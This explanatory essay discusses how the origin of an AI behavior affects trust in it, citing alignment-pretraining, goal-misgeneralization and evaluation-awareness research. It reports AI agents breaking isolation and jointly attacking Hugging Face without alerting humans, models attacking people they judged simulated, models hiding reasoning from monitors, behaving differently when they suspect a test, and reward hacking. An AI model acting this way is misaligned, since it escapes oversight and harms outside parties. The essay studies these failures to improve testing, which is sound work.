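A language model reads a great deal about AI during pretraining, including research on how AI might deceive people and science fiction in which it does. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether this affects how the model itself behaves. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each, all pretrained on about 550 billion tokens:

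- The first used ordinary web text.
- For the second, a filter removed most discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9% of the pretraining documents.
- The third used the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave badly.
- The fourth used the same amount of artificial text about AI systems that behave well in difficult situations.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' official goals or to the model's own. The researchers had based thousands of artificial documents on each of 2,671 questions and held out the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before post-training.

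| Pretraining text | Questions behind the documents | Held-out questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ordinary** | 45% | 40% |
| **Most AI discussion removed** | 31% | 22% |
| **Bad AI conduct added** | 51% | 40% |
| **Good AI conduct added** | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples made much more difference than removing bad ones. The held-out column matters most because the models had effectively practiced for the other questions. The 34-point improvement on the held-out questions shows that the good examples changed the models' answers in situations beyond those in the documents. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, on similar themes and in the same format, so the held-out set is not very different from the other.

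Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million sample conversations followed by preference tuning. When asked in a system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the bad option 34% of the time, and the model with good examples chose it 9% of the time. This 25-point gap was about two-thirds of the 36-point gap before post-training. The model with good examples also did best without the system prompt.

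The model that had read about bad AI conduct did worse than the ordinary one before post-training but better afterwards, with or without the system prompt. This may be because a model with a clear idea of bad conduct can more easily learn to avoid it. Whatever the reason, the effect of the text depended on the post-training that followed, so it would be misleading to assign pretraining a fixed share of the credit for aligned behavior.

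The experiment may also understate the effect of post-training. The safety examples used in post-training mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. Post-training included no reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per model. In the test, models chose between two written answers, which is much simpler than working as an agent. The results are good evidence that pretraining text can influence behavior after post-training, but they don't show how much of a commercial model's behavior comes from such text.

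### Why some added values wash out

Developers don't have to add good examples from the beginning of training. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of base-model training, the model chose the bad option 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen them throughout. Adding them late required about a tenth as much artificial text.

A smaller study, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), found a less lasting effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose concern for animals because developers rarely train for it, which makes the effect of new data easier to see. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 3,000 artificial documents, such as institutional reports. These described concern for animals as part of competent work and natural for a helpful AI assistant, but contained no instructions to care. They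 trained another version on questions with compassionate answers.

On 26 questions about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 77% and the one trained on answers scored 40%. The documents supplied 5.12 million relevant tokens and the answers only 0.19 million, so this result doesn't show that documents are a better format. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they compared two whole training procedures, not just two ways of presenting the same data.

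They then trained the models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. The advantage of the documents was gone after 5,000 examples, whereas the effect that Tice and colleagues found lasted through millions of conversations.

Late timing alone can't explain the difference, because the effect of the good examples of AI conduct also lasted when they came at the end. But that version used about 500 million tokens of artificial text, roughly 100 times as much as the animal study used. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Either the amount of text or the training method could explain why concern for animals faded, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which matters more.

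de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found washing out in a larger model, which had learned from a philosophical text about impermanence to be less self-interested. Further training on harmless material could erase this behavior while leaving the model's abilities intact. The behavior lasted longer if the model had first trained on documents about the philosophy, not just on sample answers. Developers who establish the source of good conduct in one checkpoint therefore need to check that the conduct is still there in the next.

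### Do trained values carry over?

A model may behave well only in situations like the ones in its training. De la Fuente and Conmy studied this with a harmless habit, putting the final answer in a box. They trained a small model on math problems with boxed answers, then asked it other kinds of questions, such as what gift to buy. It boxed only 10.3% of those answers. When each training answer also included the rule "I always put my final answer in" a box, the model boxed 94.5%.

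De la Fuente and Conmy also tried replacing the rule with an irrelevant sentence, which said that the question came from a larger set of problems. The model still boxed 62.5% of its answers to other questions. Other irrelevant sentences gave lower figures, down to 21.5%. The researchers can't explain this. Up to 52 of the 84 points gained could come from something other than what the rule said. Without the irrelevant sentences, a researcher would have credited the rule with the whole gain, and might have concluded that the model had learned the reason for the habit and applied it more widely.

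A similar pattern appeared with concern for animals, though the control was less precise. Models trained on advice that explained why animal suffering matters showed more concern for animals on new prompts than a model trained on the same recommendations with ordinary practical reasons. They also answered coding questions normally, without bringing up animals.

A model's answers to questions seem to be an especially unreliable guide to its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues paused Mythos 5 before it attacked and asked about the situation. In many cases it said that attacking would harm a real person, yet it attacked when they let it continue from the same point. Six of the seven models in this experiment often did the same, although the gap between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the person was real, the gap was clear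 in only three models.

One explanation is that safety training carried over better to answering direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues could not test this because they knew too little about how the companies had trained the models. Their results show that a good answer in conversation is weak evidence about what a model will do as an agent, even when the question describes the action the model is about to take.

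### Constitutions and codes of conduct

An AI company's published principles may explain why its model follows them, but that depends first on how the company uses the document. Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution* in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and generally puts not undermining human oversight ahead of other aims.

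In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct with some similar aims. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. A revised version is supposed to guide development from 2027.

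If a Microsoft model had accepted a shutdown that September, training on the code could not have been the reason. The company's staff may have wanted this behavior for years and trained earlier models to show it, in which case the same aims produced both the code and the behavior. Someone could also have pasted the code into the model's prompt.

The constitution could be a cause of Claude's conduct, because Anthropic trains on it. But a particular refusal might instead come from other training examples, or from a tendency the base model already had and post-training brought out. To find out, Anthropic could train two copies of Claude that differ only in whether the constitution includes a certain principle. An unusual principle would be the most informative choice, since almost every developer trains models to follow common ones, such as refusing to help with weapons.

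Publishing a constitution makes attribution harder in the long run. Once the document is on the web, other companies may pretrain their models on it. A later model could then learn a principle from a competitor's constitution before its own developers teach it anything similar.

Claude's constitution also includes the principle of behaving "consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed." If a model trained on this principle still behaves differently when it suspects a test, the training hasn't fully worked, and the results of other tests become harder to trust.

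### When the model suspects a test

Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the findings from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

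A figure of 96% leaves very few runs for comparison. Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and it never misbehaves. If all the runs counted equally, they could be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehavior is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 runs, only 40 tell us how it behaves when it doesn't. Forty good runs are enough to rule out only rates above about 7%, since

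(1 − 0.072)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05

Even this assumes that the 40 runs are otherwise typical and that the model didn't suspect a test, and neither is safe to assume. The model may have missed the signs of a test because those runs were easier or shorter, or it may have noticed without writing it down. UK AISI found that newer models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. GPT-6 Astra could also solve math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any steps, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, reports that some of the relevant properties are weakening faster than expected.

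A model can notice that it is being tested without behaving differently because of it. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) stresses this distinction in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In Anthropic's audits, an investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge looked for signs that the model's sense of being tested had influenced a choice. The judge found strong signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

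A model that suspects its honesty is being tested may be more careful, while one that thinks nothing around it is real may see no harm in misbehaving. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it attempted an attack in 32%. We can't tell whether it would have attacked less often in a setting it believed was real.

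Awareness of being tested also makes it harder to say whether newer models have improved. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of those runs. Later Claude models did so much more often and rarely or never attacked. Without an older model that often suspects a test, or a newer one that rarely does, the better conduct could come from better training or from greater suspicion. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently choose between the two explanations. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

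To fill the missing cells, testers have to control what the model believes about its situation. They can make the test more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a setup whose runs none of the models tested as of April could reliably tell from real use, though newer models may be better at it. Testers can also tell the model about its situation directly. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching. The researchers decided which agents received this message, so the comparison shows an effect of being watched.

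Test awareness does not undermine every conclusion. In one UK AISI experiment, researchers asked Mythos 5.2 to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. It refused in 64% of runs. Because its safeguards were switched off, those refusals came from the model rather than a filter, whether or not it suspected a test.

The differences that Tice and colleagues found between their four models also stand, because only the pretraining text varied and all four answered the same questions. Even if the text worked by teaching a model which answer a tester wants, it would still have caused the differences, though they might not appear outside the test.

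Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad conduct during a test as important evidence even if the model says its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated while attacking them. Good conduct by a model that suspects it is being tested is weaker evidence. It shows that the model can work out what its testers want, but not whether it would behave the same way when it expects no one to check.

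## Does the source of a behavior matter for trusting it?

Finding the source of a behavior can take hundreds of test runs or even a newly trained model. A company that wants to use an AI system may wonder why it should bother if the system has done well on every test. The usual answer is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A behavior persists in a new situation only if whatever produces it is still present and still works there.
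2. Different sources fail under different conditions.
3. A test score alone doesn't reveal the source.
4. Therefore, a score alone doesn't justify trusting the system in conditions unlike those of the test.

When an accounting agent stays out of the payroll folder, the firm sees the same clean record whatever the reason, but the reason affects when the behavior might fail. If a lock keeps the agent out, the behavior may end when somebody unlocks the folder. If the agent is following a line in its prompt, the behavior may end when somebody rewrites the prompt. If it learned the restraint in post-training, the restraint may fail in a job unlike any it trained on.

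I say "may" because the first premise is slightly too strong. A backup, such as good training, can take over when a source fails.

The source of a behavior matters for trust only when conditions change. If the test cases are a random sample of the cases a system will face, its score predicts its future performance, whether its behavior was built in or learned. For example, a firm that checks a scanning program on 1,000 invoices picked at random from its own mail doesn't need to know how the program works, as long as the firm keeps receiving the same kinds of invoices.

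### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) examined whether agents playing the video game CoinRun had learned to look for the coin or to run to the right. They trained the agents on generated levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was next to the end wall, so both behaviors worked equally well. Then they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place.

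The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They think it may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, since an incompetent agent can only cause accidents.

Even a test with the coin moved can give a misleading score. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, but a simple program that always headed right got it in 55.5%, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent may have gained its extra 3.6 percentage points by avoiding monsters. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view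 behind it.

Armstrong and colleagues also tried a proprietary method for correcting the agent's goal. Their program explored some of the new levels without any reward and identified two possible goals: reaching the end and getting the coin. A person chose the coin, and after training on that goal the agent succeeded in 71.7% of levels. The person's choice supplied one bit of information that the original training levels lacked.

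Langosco and colleagues tested whether their agents had learned to move right or to reach the end wall. They made the wall passable, and in all 114 cases where an agent reached it, the agent kept going. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just in front of the wall. This suggests that two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin, with one favoring movement to the right and the other favoring the wall.

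When several goals earn the same reward in training, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. In another experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, showing a preference for color over shape that no designer had chosen.

More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere. More variety was needed in mazes, where agents trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept relying on its location until training spread the cheese over quite a large area.

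*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training can fail if the situations that distinguish two goals are rare enough. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for reaching a coin, and the coin is somewhere other than the end of the level in 1% of training levels. An agent that always runs to the end can still average 0.99, so training that stops at 0.99 may produce that agent. The paper proposes minimizing the largest regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. An agent that runs past a moved coin has a regret of 1 on that level, so minimizing the largest regret rules it out.

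The remedy works only for situations the training program can generate, so somebody has to think of moving the coin. It does not cover situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. Chollet calls the ability to handle such situations developer-aware generalization.

### Equal scores, different models

Two models can also differ without anyone changing the design or the data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the random choices made in training. On ordinary held-out pictures, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on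 the ordinary pictures barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

The spread among the copies matters more here than the drop, because if they had simply learned the wrong thing from the training data, they should all have failed in much the same way. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, and they found the problem in medical systems too. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one.

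Two models with equal scores can get different questions right. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two copies of a language model that are each 60% accurate but agree on only 20% of their answers, the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy.

The problem persists in newer systems. For *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained six copies of a speech recognition model from the same starting weights, again changing only the seed. The copies' error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out recordings of the kind used in training, but differed by up to 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings, where the copy that had done best on the first test did worst.

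In this experiment, the seed could affect only the order of the training data and which connections were randomly switched off during training. When no connections were switched off, most of the variation in the main measure of fairness between ethnic groups remained, which suggests that the order of the data mattered. Training on about twice as much speech, including harder recordings, reduced the seed's influence but didn't eliminate it.

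How far a habit spreads can also depend on the reason the model learns for it. Training a model to write insecure code without warning the user can cause emergent misalignment, where the model also misbehaves on unrelated subjects, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) examines models trained on the same kind of code, but with requests explaining that it was for teaching. These models wrote insecure code about as often as the others, so a coding test would have given both kinds similar scores, but they didn't normally misbehave elsewhere.

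### Are built-in rules safer?

Someone might conclude from these failures that designers should build in as much as possible. Engineers can prove that some built-in properties hold in every situation, including untested ones.

Suppose a Go program has a network that gives each board a value, *v*. The designers can define a new value, *V*, as the average of *v* over the board's eight rotations and reflections:

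V(board) = [v(version 1) + … + v(version 8)] ÷ 8

Rotating the board only changes the order of the eight terms, so *V* stays the same whatever the network's weights are. Training on rotated copies, as AlphaGo Zero did, makes the same consistency more likely but can't guarantee it for a new position.

However, the proof shows only that *V* is consistent, not that it is correct. A built-in property can persist where it no longer helps. If someone used the same averaging for chess, the guarantee would still hold, but the averaging would make the program worse, because turning a chessboard changes which way the pawns move.

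A hard limit in code has a similar weakness. If a payment program has a limit of $100 per transfer and no bugs, it will never approve a transfer of $101. But it may still let an agent spend $990 in ten transfers of $99, because the limit doesn't cap total spending, which is what the owner cares about.

These examples show that a proof can justify trust that a score cannot, and that engineers can use proofs for behavior from some sources but not others. They don't refute the argument about sources. For a limit written in code, the main things to check are whether it covers what the owner cares about and whether it can be bypassed.

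Neither built-in nor learned behavior is safer in general, because both can rely on shortcuts. Learned behavior did so in CoinRun, which is a good reason to test it under changed conditions. But a hand-written filter that blocks the word "pathogen" will miss a dangerous request that uses other words, and a learned habit may handle the rewording better. The CoinRun agents that trained with more varied coin positions also show that learned behavior doesn't always depend on a shortcut.

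### Origin and present mechanism

Another objection is that a behavior's history doesn't matter once we know what produces it now. If one robot learned Latin and another received a copy of its weights, both will translate the same sentence equally well. The experiments with random seeds strengthen this objection, because models with almost identical histories behaved differently.

I think the objection is correct but incomplete. The argument's first premise is about whatever produces the behavior when it occurs, so the present mechanism matters, not its origin. But researchers can seldom read the mechanism of a large model directly, and they can use its history to work out where to look.

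In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. The models almost always behaved well on standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. The researchers then added a system prompt requesting answers as Python strings, a format that resembled the training on code. With this prompt, when insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 gave them 31.2% of the time.

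Later training on 10,000 harmless conversations didn't fully solve the problem. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, 8.7% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

A tester who knew nothing about the training would have had little reason to ask about fishing trips. Testers couldn't tell from the behavior's origin how often the model would misbehave, but knowing the origin helped them choose a test that measured it.

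A behavior's training history is a less reliable guide to exactly when the behavior will appear. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to confine bad behavior to prompts containing a made-up word. Prompts that negated the original instruction, or replaced the word with ordinary English synonyms, often still brought out the behavior. The strength of this effect varied widely across random seeds, so developers would have to test each finished model.

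### Testing the whole system

The source of a system's good behavior matters because parts of the system can fail, and people can replace them or switch them off. A score for the whole system doesn't show which of those changes would be dangerous. Testing the complete system is still necessary, since its parts interact and users rarely use a model alone.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit security flaws. It had switched off its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other.

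The isolation failed. METR, an independent evaluator, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' own dispositions now determined what they did. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, but METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited their actions. One agent declined to take part, and METR found none that tried to alert a human. Some details may be wrong because METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyze the records.

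As long as isolation works, an agent that would attack outsiders and one that wouldn't have the same record of attacks, namely none. To tell them apart, testers have to examine the isolation and the agents' dispositions separately. They also have to consider how many agents will run. If a single agent had a 0.1% chance of finding a way through a barrier, the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents would find it, each trying independently, would be

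1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

and that agent might tell the others.

The type of task mattered too. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. A test with only solvable tasks might have given a much more reassuring picture of the same models.

METR didn't investigate how the behavior arose in training, but OpenAI did. It found that some training tasks were impossible to complete as intended, and that training sometimes rewarded models for finding a way around the problem. Attempts to do so became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack. OpenAI also believes that the agents learned to improvise ways to communicate from training with an official collaboration tool. This account is plausible, but it is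 based on a review of past runs, and confirming it would require retraining the model without those rewards.

OpenAI's later experiments support testing the whole system. In preliminary tests, the prompt and scaffold from its coding product could reduce the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task to less than 1% of its earlier level. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often customers would see such attacks. But the reduction depended on parts that the July tests deliberately left out, so a customer who uses a different prompt and scaffold can't count on it.

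OpenAI's report recommends several independent security controls because no single one is fully robust. If two barriers each fail once in 100 attempts and the failures are unrelated, they fail together only once in 10,000 attempts. If they share a flaw, they may fail together once in 100. An agent's own restraint can serve as an extra barrier, but only if it doesn't depend on the same thing as the others. For example, an agent that holds back only because it believes its isolation can't be broken adds no protection when that isolation fails.

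### Matching the test to the source

The table lists a suitable test for each source. Most behaviors have more than one source, so testers will often need several of these.

| Source of the behavior | When it can be expected to hold | What test would check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A limit or barrier in code** | While it covers every route and the code has no exploitable flaw | Prove what the code guarantees, then have skilled attackers look for a way around it |
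| **A property of the architecture** | Always, if there is a proof, but it helps only where the designers' assumption is true | Check the proof, then try cases where the assumption is false |
| **The system prompt or scaffold** | While nobody changes it and the model still follows it | Remove or reword one part and keep the rest fixed |
| **Pretraining text** | In situations like those in the text, unless later training overrides it | Train models with and without the text, and test them again after post-training |
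| **Post-training** | In situations that resemble the training in the ways the model relies on | Separate the intended goal from likely substitutes, and include cues from the training data |
| **Something the system worked out while running** | While its notes or memory remain and the task keeps the same rules | Clear the memory, or change a rule and see whether the system adapts |
| **Lack of opportunity** | Until an opportunity arises | Offer a harmless opportunity that the system can't tell from a real one |
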